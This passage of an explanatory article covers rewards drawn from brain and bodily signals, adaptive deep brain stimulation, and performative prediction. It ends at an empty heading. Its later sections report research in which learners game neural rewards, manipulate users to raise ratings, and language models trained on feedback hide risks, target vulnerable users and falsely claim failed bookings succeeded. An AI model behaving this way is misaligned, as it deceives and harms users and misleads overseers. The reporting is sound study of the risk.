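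A robot that makes more errors can even receive more reward. Suppose one robot makes errors 5% of the time and another makes them 20% of the time. With the original rates, the first sets off the detector after 27.5% of its actions and the second after 35%, so the first receives more reward. Now suppose the second robot always makes the same small error, and the watcher gets used to it. If the detector catches only 30% of those errors, with the false alarm rate unchanged, the second robot sets it off after only 26% of its actions and receives more reward than the first. This reversal happens once the detector catches fewer than 37.5% of the second robot's errors.

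### Unsurprising instead of correct

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour leads to fewer alarms, so an agent could in principle end up like the second robot without planning to deceive the watcher. It might do very little, or repeat an error until the person expects it. It might also spread an error out. The July paper's classifier uses EEG windows that begin when the person sees the result of an action, but an arm that veers off course by 2 degrees at a time gives the brain no clear moment to react to, even though it is 30 degrees off after fifteen steps.

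None of these experiments shows a live agent learning to do this. The closest result is the cautious arm in the November paper, which had the fewest collisions and the lowest success rate when the neural reward counted most. The recordings could not get used to the arm, however, so any change in the watcher is ruled out as the cause. (The collision figures are also very noisy, with a standard deviation about eight times the mean at that weight and three to five times the mean at the others.)

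Even when h and f are constant, an idle arm can earn more reward than one that attempts the task. Suppose an idle arm makes no errors, so it earns an average of 0.25w per step, while an active arm makes errors in 20% of steps and earns 0.15w. Over 1,000 steps with w = 0.3, the idle arm earns 75 and the active arm 45. If completing the task brings a bonus of 40, the active arm's total rises to 85, more than the idle arm's. At w = 0.5, the idle arm earns 125 and the active arm only 115 with the bonus, so the best policy is to do nothing. A live watcher might soon see idleness itself as an error, which would correct this, but a recording can't adapt in that way.

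More evidence suggests that convincing errors escape the brain's notice. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* recorded EEG from 27 people as they checked image descriptions written by an AI model. When they misjudged a false description, their brains didn't show the usual responses associated with checking facts. The study didn't measure error-related potentials or train the model on the results. But if a model's reward depended on such responses, false statements that people believe would not reduce it.

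The task reward offers some protection, since the agent still gets no bonus for a can it didn't deliver. But it helps only when the software can detect success, and the neural reward is most attractive for tasks where the software can't.

Another option is to take the person out of the loop. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* recorded the EEG of 20 people in a driving simulator as they reacted to sudden events. A neural network learned to predict the strength of the brain response from the scene alone, and its predictions became part of the reward for a driving agent. The reward no longer depends on a person's attention, which the agent could wear down, but the agent may find scenes in which the network wrongly predicts a weak response. The network also learned from responses to sudden events, which aren't always mistakes.

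In a live test, people would need to watch an agent for many hours while it learned from their brain responses, and researchers would need to count its errors independently. If the watchers' error responses became less frequent but the agent's errors did not, the agent would have gained reward by changing those responses. The same problem can arise with any bodily signal that a system tries to raise or lower.

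### Wrong goal or unexpected method

An agent can also be correct and surprising, for instance when it finds a better route than the one the person had in mind. If every error response counts as a penalty, the agent learns to do things the way people expect. *Neural Value Alignment*, by Xin Xu and colleagues, describes a system that tries to distinguish these surprises from mistakes. The paper was published online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026, and Uko (2026) reported on the system that October in *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent*.

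KAIST, the South Korean university that led the work with Microsoft Research Asia, gives the example of someone picking up a cup, who may want to drink or to hand it to another person. Someone who is thirsty may be just as happy with a bottle of water. The researchers recorded EEG from people watching an AI perform tasks and found different patterns for two kinds of mismatch. A reward prediction error occurs when the AI has misunderstood the goal, and a state prediction error occurs when it has the right goal but pursues it in an unexpected way. The EEG showed a third distinct pattern when both errors happened together.

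A deep-learning classifier identifies whether the brain's response signals a state prediction error or a reward prediction error. After a state prediction error, the AI keeps the goal and changes its method. After a reward prediction error, it searches for the goal again. In simulations, the version that used both signals adapted faster to a sudden change in a person's goal than versions that used only one signal or only observed behaviour. It also performed better than existing methods when some of the neural feedback was missing. Real people watched the AI, but the evidence that it can correct itself comes from simulation and doesn't show how a person would react to an AI that kept revising its estimate of their goal.

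This approach depends heavily on how well the classifier separates the two signals. Suppose that 80 of every 100 error responses concern the method and 20 concern the goal, and that the classifier sorts 75% of each kind correctly. It then labels 35 responses as goal errors, but 20 of them are really about the method, so an AI that abandons its goal after each one would abandon correct goals more often than wrong ones. Waiting for several responses before giving up a goal would help, but the AI would then pursue wrong goals for longer.

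Even if the method sorted the two signals perfectly, it would detect only the mismatches that people notice. Someone who hasn't realised that the AI is pursuing the wrong goal produces neither signal.

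## Systems that act in order to raise or lower a bodily response

The error response helped the simulated robots described above learn a task. In other systems, the goal is to change the signal itself. A relaxation app might slow its music until the listener's heart rate reaches 70 beats per minute and then try to keep it there. A video feed might search for the clips that raise a viewer's skin conductance most, with no target level. Unlike neurofeedback, which teaches people to change the signal themselves, these systems change it by acting on the person, who doesn't have to try or even know it is happening.

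### Holding a signal at a set value

Call the signal s and the value the system aims for s*. At each step, the system measures the gap, s* − s, and acts on the person with a strength of k times that gap. The engineer chooses k, the system's gain. The body's responsiveness, g, is how far the signal moves for each unit of action. The signal therefore changes by g × k × (s* − s), which gives

s_next = s + gk(s* − s)

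Subtracting both sides from s* shows what happens to the gap:

s* − s_next = (1 − gk)(s* − s)

Each step multiplies the gap between the listener's heart rate and the target by 1 − gk. The gap shrinks to zero only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so gk must be between 0 and 2. If the listener's heart rate is 74 and the target is 70, the gap is 4 before the first step and 4(1 − gk) after it.

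| Step | Heart rate with gk = 0.5 | Heart rate with gk = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 74 | 74 |
| 1 | 72 | 64 |
| 2 | 71 | 79 |
| 3 | 70.5 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 70.25 | 90.25 |

With gk = 0.5, the gap halves at each step. With gk = 2.5, the multiplier is −1.5, so every correction overshoots and the gap grows by half. Music can't move a heart rate that far, so in practice the app would push it back and forth between the highest and lowest rates music can produce.

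Delayed readings narrow the range of gk in which the loop settles. If each action depends on the reading from one step earlier, gk must be between 0 and 1. Skin conductance responds slowly, so a system that corrects it several times a second needs a low gain.

The engineer controls k but not g, which differs between people and can change as they tire or get used to the music. Software can estimate g from how the signal moved after each action, which adds a learning loop to the control loop. Suppose the true value of g is 1, k is 1, and the app acts to lower the heart rate by 4 beats per minute. The listener stands up at the same time, which adds 2, so the heart rate falls by only 2. The software estimates g as 0.5 and doubles k to compensate. Now gk is 2, and the heart rate swings around the target without settling.

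### Adjusting a task to the operator's engagement

People who only monitor an automated system can lose track of the situation and react badly to a sudden change. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, described a NASA system that switched a task between manual and automatic control according to the operator's EEG. They compared several indices of engagement, and the best was

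engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Beta activity often increases with arousal, while theta activity tends to be higher when attention is low. *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995) explains how an engagement index was used to switch a tracking task between a person and a computer. Under negative feedback, the computer took over the task when the index was rising and gave it back when the index was falling. Manual control should then raise engagement again, which keeps the index from moving far in either direction. Positive feedback reversed the rule, so people got the task when their engagement was rising and lost it when their engagement was falling.

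Positive feedback would be undesirable in a cockpit, but it was useful for testing the index. If an index follows engagement, the system should switch modes more often under negative feedback than under positive feedback. If the index is only noise, the system should switch equally often under both. Comparing the two therefore tests an index without another measure of engagement.

Pope and colleagues had only six participants, so Freeman repeated the experiment with 36 students. The students used a joystick for the tracking task in three 16-minute trials, and the feedback changed between negative and positive every four minutes. Freeman tried three indices, which the software updated every two seconds. Only the index Pope had favoured consistently produced more switching under negative feedback than under positive feedback.

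Tracking was also slightly better under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 compared with 12.03. These figures cover only periods of manual control and come from 18 of the students, because the others' performance data were lost to technical problems. The advantage did not differ significantly between the indices, even though two of them had failed the switching test. With six people per index, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but it remains unclear whether people tracked better because the system had regulated their engagement.

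The rule also responded only to whether the index was rising or falling, regardless of its level. A drowsy operator whose index rose slightly would have had the task taken away just when they needed it. Freeman suggested testing a rule based on the index's level, which would be closer to the equation above.

Later systems have tried to change the operator's arousal instead of the task. *The present and future of neural interfaces* (Valeriani, Santoro and Ienca, 2022) mentions one by Faller and colleagues (2019), in which people flew through a virtual course hard enough to make them tense and then fail. Software estimated their arousal from EEG and played it back to them as sound. With accurate feedback, they flew for longer before failing, and measurements of their pupils and heartbeats indicated lower arousal. Flying time is measured independently of the EEG, so it provides a separate check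 on whether lowering the signal helped. The best level of arousal for such a task is presumably moderate, because a pilot can also be too relaxed.

### Brain stimulation that changes its own control signal

Parkinson's disease causes slowness, stiffness and often tremor. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), an implant sends electrical pulses to a structure deep in the brain, usually the subthalamic nucleus. Conventional DBS delivers the same pulses all day, although symptoms ease and return as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. Adaptive DBS changes the strength of the pulses according to a brain signal that the implant records. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) explains that most devices use beta activity, which is stronger when patients are off their medication and weakens as slowness and stiffness ease.

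Stimulation also suppresses beta activity, so the device reduces the signal that switched it on. This negative feedback loop has two common versions. A single-threshold device increases stimulation when beta stays above a set value. According to *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?*, the device estimates beta every 100 milliseconds, typically waits 200 to 500 milliseconds, and then takes about 250 milliseconds to change the strength. The delay lets short bursts of beta pass and targets the long ones that accompany symptoms. *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports that early trials of this approach shortened the long bursts.

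A dual-threshold device increases stimulation above an upper value and reduces it below a lower one. It adjusts over minutes, so it follows the medication cycle and does not respond to individual bursts. In the typical settings given by Koeglsperger and colleagues, a patient whose beta power ranges from 10 to 30 units would have a single threshold at 20, halfway through the range, or dual thresholds at 14 and 26, a fifth of the way in from each end.

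Clinicians set these thresholds and the limits on stimulation strength, and they choose which contacts record and stimulate. The device measures beta and adjusts the strength within those limits, but it does not revise its own rule. "Adaptive" therefore refers to the control loop, while clinicians carry out the learning loop by reviewing the recordings and resetting the thresholds. Controllers that learn during use remain rare in people, partly because they need so much computing power, as Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues (2025) note in *From Neural Sensing to Stimulation*.

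Human review doesn't remove the feedback problem, because stimulation has already altered the recordings. Suppose months of treatment reduce the patient's highest beta power from 30 to 20. Applying the same formula to the new range would lower the upper threshold from 26 to 18, so the device would increase stimulation at beta levels that previously triggered no increase. The beta recording alone can't show whether the patient still has symptoms and may need the increase, or whether the lower peaks mean that the treatment is working and the increase is unnecessary.

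The control signal appears to change even within a session. In the early experiments described in *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, stimulation tended to be on for less and less time, although the threshold stayed the same. The patients may have needed less stimulation as its effects built up, but a gradual weakening of the recorded signal would have looked the same in the device's log.

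Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used a signal that stimulation helps to create. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024) describes faster rhythms, called gamma oscillations, that synchronise with the pulses. Koeglsperger and colleagues put their frequency at about half that of the stimulation, so pulses at 130 Hz would produce a rhythm near 65 Hz. This synchronised rhythm tracked the patients' medication state better than beta did. The researchers chose the signals by analysing each patient's data.

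### Does adaptive stimulation work better?

The UCSF trial had the most encouraging result. Four men received adaptive and conventional stimulation in a random order, without knowing which was on. Each had named his most bothersome symptom, and adaptive stimulation reduced it by 50%, according to UCSF's *Taming Parkinson's Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers* (2024). Quality of life also improved. Four patients are too few to show how often adaptive stimulation would help this much, particularly since the team had closely tailored the treatment to each of them.

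The largest trial, ADAPT-PD, tested beta-based stimulation at home. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 68 people enrolled, of whom 40 tried the dual-threshold version and 35 the single-threshold version. The main measure was "on-time", the hours a day when symptoms were well controlled without troublesome involuntary movements. People could lose on-time and still meet the trial's goal, as long as they lost less than two hours a day compared with conventional DBS. The researchers set that limit after the fact. In the trial, 91% of people with dual thresholds and 79% with a single threshold met the goal.

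Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 22 people had more on-time with dual-threshold adaptive stimulation than with conventional DBS, and 13 had less. With a single threshold, 13 had more and 16 had less. The average gain with dual thresholds was 1.4 hours, but this came from an exploratory analysis, and participants knew when they had changed from conventional to adaptive treatment. A third of those enrolled were not included in the analysis because they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals weren't good enough.

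Smaller trials add to the doubts. *Chronic adaptive versus conventional DBS response patterns in Parkinson's disease*, a double-blind trial in which nine patients spent a month on each treatment, found no significant difference between the two. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients reported better overall well-being with adaptive DBS, and six chose to stay on it, but the patients knew which treatment they were getting.

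*Effectiveness of Adaptive/Closed-loop Deep Brain Stimulation Compared to Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation* (Dagostini, Rech and Fruett, 2026) pooled the randomised trials and found a standardised difference in motor scores of −0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.23, which slightly favours adaptive stimulation but is compatible with no effect. The conference abstract warrants caution because it counts four trials in one sentence and at least six in another. It also reports that ADAPT-PD favoured conventional DBS on motor scores, whereas Koeglsperger and colleagues describe a modest advantage for dual thresholds.

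For Parkinson's disease, adaptive DBS seems about as good as conventional DBS on average, and better for some patients whom nobody can yet identify in advance. The claim by Miao (2026) that closed-loop stimulation in general has "demonstrably achieved superior efficacy" is therefore too strong for this disease.

Newer work targets more specific problems, such as walking in Parkinson's disease. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation timed to gait phase improves walking* (2025) describes how UCSF researchers found brain signals that accompany each leg's movement in five patients and programmed the implants to adjust stimulation as the leg swings forward. UCSF's *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson's Patients' Every Step* (2026) adds that the implant does this without an external computer. In the laboratory, the patients' steps became more symmetrical and less variable, according to Piedmont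 Exedra's *UCSF researchers develop brain implant that responds as Parkinson's patients move* (2026). An algorithm searched for the control signal, but the outcome was how people walked, which anyone can check without reading the brain signal.

### Pushing a signal as far as it will go

A system that maximises a bodily signal has no target level, s*, at which to stop. It keeps searching for actions that raise the signal further until it runs out of actions or the body stops responding.

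In two 2019 experiments, researchers generated images to control the activity of single neurons and small groups of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used a neural network that turns a list of numbers into an image. They showed a monkey a set of these images while recording a neuron, kept the lists that had made it fire most, and mixed and slightly altered them to produce the next set. Over many rounds, the images came to make the neuron fire more than the natural pictures used for comparison did. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo instead built a computer model that predicted the neurons' responses and used it to design images. These images pushed the neurons beyond their usual range of activity, and some raised activity at one recording site while keeping it low at others.

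This experiment reversed the roles in Fetz's, because the software did the learning and the monkey only had to look. The researchers wanted to know what the neurons respond to, so the neural signal was itself the goal. The images often mixed fragments of shapes and textures, and nothing suggests that the monkeys liked them or found them useful.

In 2021, Spapé and colleagues used a similar method to generate faces that people would find attractive. Thirty participants looked at computer-generated faces while a classifier used their EEG to pick out the ones they found attractive. The software then combined the numerical codes of those faces to generate a new one for each person. In a double-blind comparison with control faces, participants generally found the faces made for them attractive, which confirmed that the EEG signal had served its purpose. But the software did not keep optimising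 over repeated rounds. A longer search might have produced strange or alarming faces instead, because the EEG response to an attractive face partly reflects attention, which those faces can also attract.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the pulse to train a simulated car. When people are startled or anxious, blood moves away from the skin and the pulse measured at a finger gets weaker. Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes, and a neural network learned to predict the strength of their pulse from the view ahead. A reinforcement-learning agent then drove the car and received

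total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength

where λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher predicted pulse strength means a calmer driver. The task reward was the car's speed, its distance from the start or a bonus for reaching a goal, with a penalty of 10 for a crash. The extra reward helped because the predicted pulse weakened before a collision, so the agent received a warning while it could still learn which action had caused the danger.

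Intermediate weights, such as λ = 0.25, worked best over ten runs. With a very low λ, the car avoided collisions by hardly moving. Similarly, the robot arm in the earlier calculation got more reward by staying idle when the neural reward was weighted too heavily.

No driver was in the loop while the agent learned, so the experiment can't show how people would react to the car. It also used the pulse model from the driver whose responses the network had predicted worst, although McDuff and Kapoor say the other models gave similar results. A reward based on predicted pulse worked better than one for staying away from walls, which suggests the network had learned something beyond wall avoidance. Training a network on pulse recordings shuffled in time would be a stronger test of whether that information came from the drivers' physiological responses.

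### When the signal and the goal separate

A car that hardly moves causes little stress, but it is useless. Similarly, a relaxation app meant to help someone work without stress would record success if the listener dozed off, gave up on the work that was making them tense, or felt too low to react to anything. A falling heart rate doesn't distinguish these outcomes from the intended one.

High arousal is just as ambiguous. Skin conductance rises with both fear and delight, so a system that measures nothing else can't distinguish entertaining someone from frightening them. If a funny clip raises a viewer's skin conductance by 2 units and a threatening one raises it by 3, a video feed designed to raise arousal will choose the threatening one. A system that holds arousal at a set value is less likely to push it to extremes, but may interrupt someone enjoying a fast game.

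Even a well-studied medical signal reflects only part of what a treatment is meant to improve. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that beta activity explains 17 to 20% of the variation in motor symptoms between patients and doesn't measure tremor. Suppose beta also accounted for 20% of the variation within one patient and directly caused it. Holding beta steady would then reduce the standard deviation of the symptoms by only about 11%, because √0.8 is about 0.89. Koeglsperger and colleagues caution that beta might be more informative within a patient than between patients, so this calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. Movement and the heart's electrical activity can also contaminate beta recordings and cause the device to change the stimulation by mistake.

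Successful control also makes the signal less informative. If a device keeps beta activity within a narrow range, the log will show a steady signal on both the patient's good days and bad days, and the remaining changes in symptoms must come mostly from other causes.

### Anchoring the signal to what people report

Nobody has to rely on the signal alone. A company can ask listeners whether they feel better, and doctors can measure how well patients move. If they use those results to choose the signal, set its target value and decide whether to continue, an imperfect signal can still be useful. The UCSF trial started from the symptom that bothered each patient most, and participants could switch off the adaptive mode with a hand-held device. McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the weight of the pulse reward during training, so that it helped the car learn to avoid crashes early in training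 but contributed almost nothing later.

This reply is largely right, but reports and clinical scores come too rarely to guide each action. A single-threshold implant estimates beta ten times a second, or 18,000 times between entries in a diary that a patient fills in every half hour. The diary can show that the settings work on average, but not which changes in stimulation helped. A signal can also stop tracking the outcome after calibration, and nobody will notice until someone checks the outcome again.

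Expectations also affect reports. In the early experiments with adaptive DBS, motor scores improved by 66% when the raters knew about the treatment and by 50% when they did not. Both figures suggest a real benefit, but a system calibrated on ratings from people who knew about the treatment would partly learn to meet their expectations.

Different anchors can also conflict. About 45% of ADAPT-PD's patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed less on-time than with conventional DBS. They may have valued steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at certain hours or a greater sense of control, none of which on-time measures. Or they may have liked having the newer treatment. A system that maximised on-time would have taken the adaptive mode away from these patients, but following their preference would have meant more hours of poorly controlled symptoms. The patient is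 usually in the best position to decide which matters more, though stimulation may affect mood and thinking, so the patient's judgement isn't fully independent of the treatment.

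## When a learner gains by changing its user

Relaxation apps and brain stimulators change bodily signals on purpose, but a system that only has to predict something about a person can also change that person, because people react to predictions. If the system retrains on those reactions, it may become accurate by making its own predictions come true. Under some kinds of training, it can also score better by changing the person than by predicting them well.

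### A stress tracker that causes stress

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that forecast which patients will soon be readmitted and give them extra care, which prevents some of the readmissions.

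Imagine a wristband that shows its wearer a stress score. Without the score, the wearer's stress averages 50. Seeing the score raises it:

average stress = 50 + 0.5 × score

Each week, the software sets the new score to the average of the wearer's own stress ratings from the week before.

| Week | Score shown | Average stress | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first score | None | 50 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
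| 2 | 75 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 93.75 | 6.25 |
| Eventually | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The tracker ends up perfectly accurate, but its wearer is twice as stressed as they would be without it. The tracker's error halves every week, so by that measure the software is improving. The stored ratings show the wearer's stress rising, but not that the score caused the rise.

Smaller effects can be even harder to find. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) proves that in some simplified learning processes, a model's past performance may not be enough to predict how drift will affect its performance at the next step.

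### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data people produce while a model with settings θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ), which it helped produce.

A model is performatively stable if no other settings would fit D(θ) better, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data it would produce. To find the optimum, engineers need to know how people would have reacted to models that were never deployed. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) also emphasises this difference between stability and optimality.

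The score of 100 is stable. It is also optimal if the wearer's ratings scatter by the same amount around every average, because the score's average error is zero. Neither definition takes account of how stressed the wearer is.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The constant ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data, the farthest they can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance their points must move to turn one set into the other. For the tracker, ε is 0.5 because one extra point of score adds half a point of stress.

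The constant γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point. When γ is large, even slightly wrong settings fit noticeably worse, so the data clearly determine the best settings. The constant β (beta) limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the settings or a data point change by one unit. When β is large, a small change in the data can change the best settings a lot.

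The tracker uses squared error, (y − θ)², where y is the wearer's rating and θ is the score. Its slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − y), which changes by 2 when either θ or y changes by 1, so γ and β are both 2 and ε has to be below 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. This factor is 0.5 for the tracker, so the distance falls from 50 points to 25 and then 12.5.

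If each point of score added 1.2 points of stress, the score would go from 50 to 110 to 182 and keep rising until it reached the top of the scale. An all-or-nothing reaction can also prevent retraining from settling. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a low prediction always produces a high outcome and a high prediction always produces a low one, so the retrained model alternates between the two indefinitely. A wearer who overworked after every low score and rested completely after every high one would make the score alternate in the same way.

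The theorem fits real trackers only loosely. It requires a kind of loss that neural networks generally don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal settings, which suits a wearer who sees only the score. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. But someone who has seen high scores for a year may have stopped caring about them or become more anxious.

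### When exaggeration improves accuracy

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. Their formula also fits a wristband that forecasts each morning whether the afternoon will be tense. Suppose that after a restless night

chance of a tense afternoon = 0.7 + 0.25 × (forecast − 0.5)

and that calm nights work the same way in reverse. A forecast of 0.5 leaves the chance at 70%. If the software starts by forecasting 0.7, the true chance becomes 0.75, so it retrains to 0.75, then to 0.7625, and settles at about 0.767. At that point the forecast is correct.

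Yet a forecast of 0.9 has a smaller average squared error, 0.170 compared with 0.179 for the correct forecast. It raises the true chance of a tense afternoon to 0.8, so it is too high, but it also makes tense afternoons more predictable. The model that minimizes this error therefore overestimates the chance, and the wearer has more tense afternoons after restless nights.

Stable and optimal models are close together when people hardly react to predictions. Under Perdomo and colleagues' conditions, their settings differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can otherwise be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that reduce performative risk directly. In the wristband example, such an algorithm would move towards the forecast of 0.9. An engineer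 who wants only to inform the wearer should prefer the stable forecast, even though its measured error is larger.

### Side effects and incentives

The stress tracker was fitted to last week's ratings. It raised its wearer's stress because of how the wearer reacted to the score, not because doing so reduced its error. If seeing the score had made the wearer relax, the same software would have left them calmer. A learner that settles on the forecast of 0.9 is different because the wearer's reaction reduces its error.

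*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. The change can be welcome, as when a warning system helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. A learner has an incentive to cause such a change if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A learner with too little data or capacity may still fail to exploit a revealed incentive.

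The forecasting example contains an incentive to exaggerate, but ordinary retraining does not reveal it because each update treats past afternoons as fixed. A learner that tried different forecasts and kept those with the lowest error could discover this incentive, even if it considered only one afternoon at a time.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as influencing someone if their way of evaluating outcomes, which depends on their preferences, beliefs and emotions, develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. A goal creates an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it influences the person.

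### The argument that training will reward influence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system's outputs affect the user.
2. The affected user gives the system more reward.
3. Training credits the earlier outputs for that reward.
4. Training therefore makes those outputs more common.

A system can learn to change its user without a plan and without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose recommender can expose him to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100. Showing him none earns 0, while exposing him at every step earns a total of 0 over two steps and 100 over three. A recommender that maximises total reward over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

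There is strong evidence that these systems can change their users. People learn to work with decoders, and brain stimulation changes symptoms. Users may not notice the change. In decoded neurofeedback, people's perception improved although they couldn't say what the training had rewarded.

The second premise holds only for some kinds of influence. When a user and a decoder change together without losing accuracy, the change earns no extra reward, so training neither encourages nor prevents it. Clickbait raises engagement at first but lowers it later, once people stop trusting the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored training its recommender over a longer time horizon.

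But a longer horizon can make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the change in the user is permanent and raises the long-run average reward. If changing someone lowers the reward by 100 points once and then raises it by one point a day, the learner makes up the loss in 100 days and gains after that. So no single horizon removes every incentive for influence.

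### How the incentive can return

The third premise seems easiest to remove. If training rewards each output only for its immediate result, it should not reward the learner for changing the user's later behaviour. The outputs can still change that behaviour as a side effect, as with the stress tracker.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a simulated agent plays against its previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 points but raises its next reward by 1 point. An agent that learns only from its current reward should never cooperate, so frequent cooperation shows that the agent is responding to the hidden incentive to raise its next reward.

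Ordinary learning algorithms almost never cooperated, but the incentive to cooperate returned with population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the software periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but agents that had been cooperating tended to score well at each comparison, so the software copied them. Cooperation was more common with short intervals between comparisons, which allowed more rounds of copying, and with large populations, which were more likely to contain an unusual cooperator.

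Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without selection. They tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent continued to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating (0 points) with defecting after defecting (−0.5 points). It had too few examples of switching to learn that defecting always gives a higher immediate reward.

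Moving agents between copies of the game, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another, brought cooperation close to its normal level in most settings. This supports the explanation that agents had been benefiting from their own earlier moves. But cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and a comparison after every step.

The researchers also simulated a news service whose readers became more interested in any topic it recommended, and were more or less likely to return depending on how much the topic interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had built some change into the simulation, and population-based training increased it only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Moving recommenders between groups of readers did not work well here.

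These were simple simulations, but a company could make the same kind of selection by comparing versions of a product. Suppose it gives half its customers the wristband with stable forecasts and the other half the wristband that exaggerates, then keeps the version with the smaller error. With about 7,800 forecasts from each version, the exaggerating version's advantage would typically be two standard errors. A company with 16,000 customers could collect that much data in a day. It would then keep the version that makes people tenser after a bad night, even if nobody on the team wanted that.

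### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when language models learn from users' ratings. They repeatedly retrained a safety-trained model on conversations in which other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. Each conversation lasted only one or two steps.

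In one setting, simulated users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. This result matches each step of the argument, but the researchers built the second premise into the simulation, and they describe that set-up as unrealistic. The result therefore shows what training does when influencing users leads to higher ratings, but not how often that would happen with real users.

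In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour mainly with them. The model replied only once in each conversation, so it was exploiting preferences the users already had rather than changing them. A longer conversation could involve both dangers.

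In a third setting, a booking tool failed and the model learned to tell users their booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but began to discourage users from making the trip, which also avoided the bad rating that came with admitting a failure.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They suspect that their training method was too unstable to benefit from the longer horizon. Their study had no real users either, but they cite one by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

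*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalised model could gradually shift a user's preferences towards whatever is commercially or politically valuable, while appearing to serve the user. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it, and conversations of one or two steps can't show how someone would change over months.

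### Why bodily signals are different

A person wearing a heart-rate sensor can't choose which moments affect their heart rate, whereas they could choose not to press a thumbs-up button. They also can't correct a misleading reading as easily as they could undo a click. They can take the sensor off, but then they lose whatever it does for them. Someone who speaks through an implant would have to give up that means of speaking to withhold their data.

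Bodily signals may also reflect influence that the user hasn't noticed. A system that detects such a reaction could learn to repeat what caused it, and the user would have no reason to object. Ratings at least require the user to decide whether they liked something.

Neural and physiological signals are available much more often than ratings, but they are noisier. Suppose a video feed shows 120 clips an hour and the viewer rates one in a hundred, or about one an hour. The feed could measure the viewer's skin conductance after every clip, but if each reading contained ten times as much random error as a rating, it would take 100 readings to match one rating, and the feed would learn at roughly the same speed from either. Combining data from thousands of people reduces the noise, so a system could learn what affects most people sooner than what affects a particular person.

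Bodily signals are also harder to fake. Fybish and Susnjak mention patients who might exaggerate their symptoms so that a model classifies them as high-risk and they get extra care. Few people could do this with skin conductance, which makes the data more trustworthy. But people who dislike a feed can also avoid clicking on things that interest them so that it stops showing them more, and they would lose most of that defence if the feed learned from bodily signals instead. They would keep some control, because people can learn to change their EEG and can contaminate it by clenching their jaw.

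### Whose preferences should count

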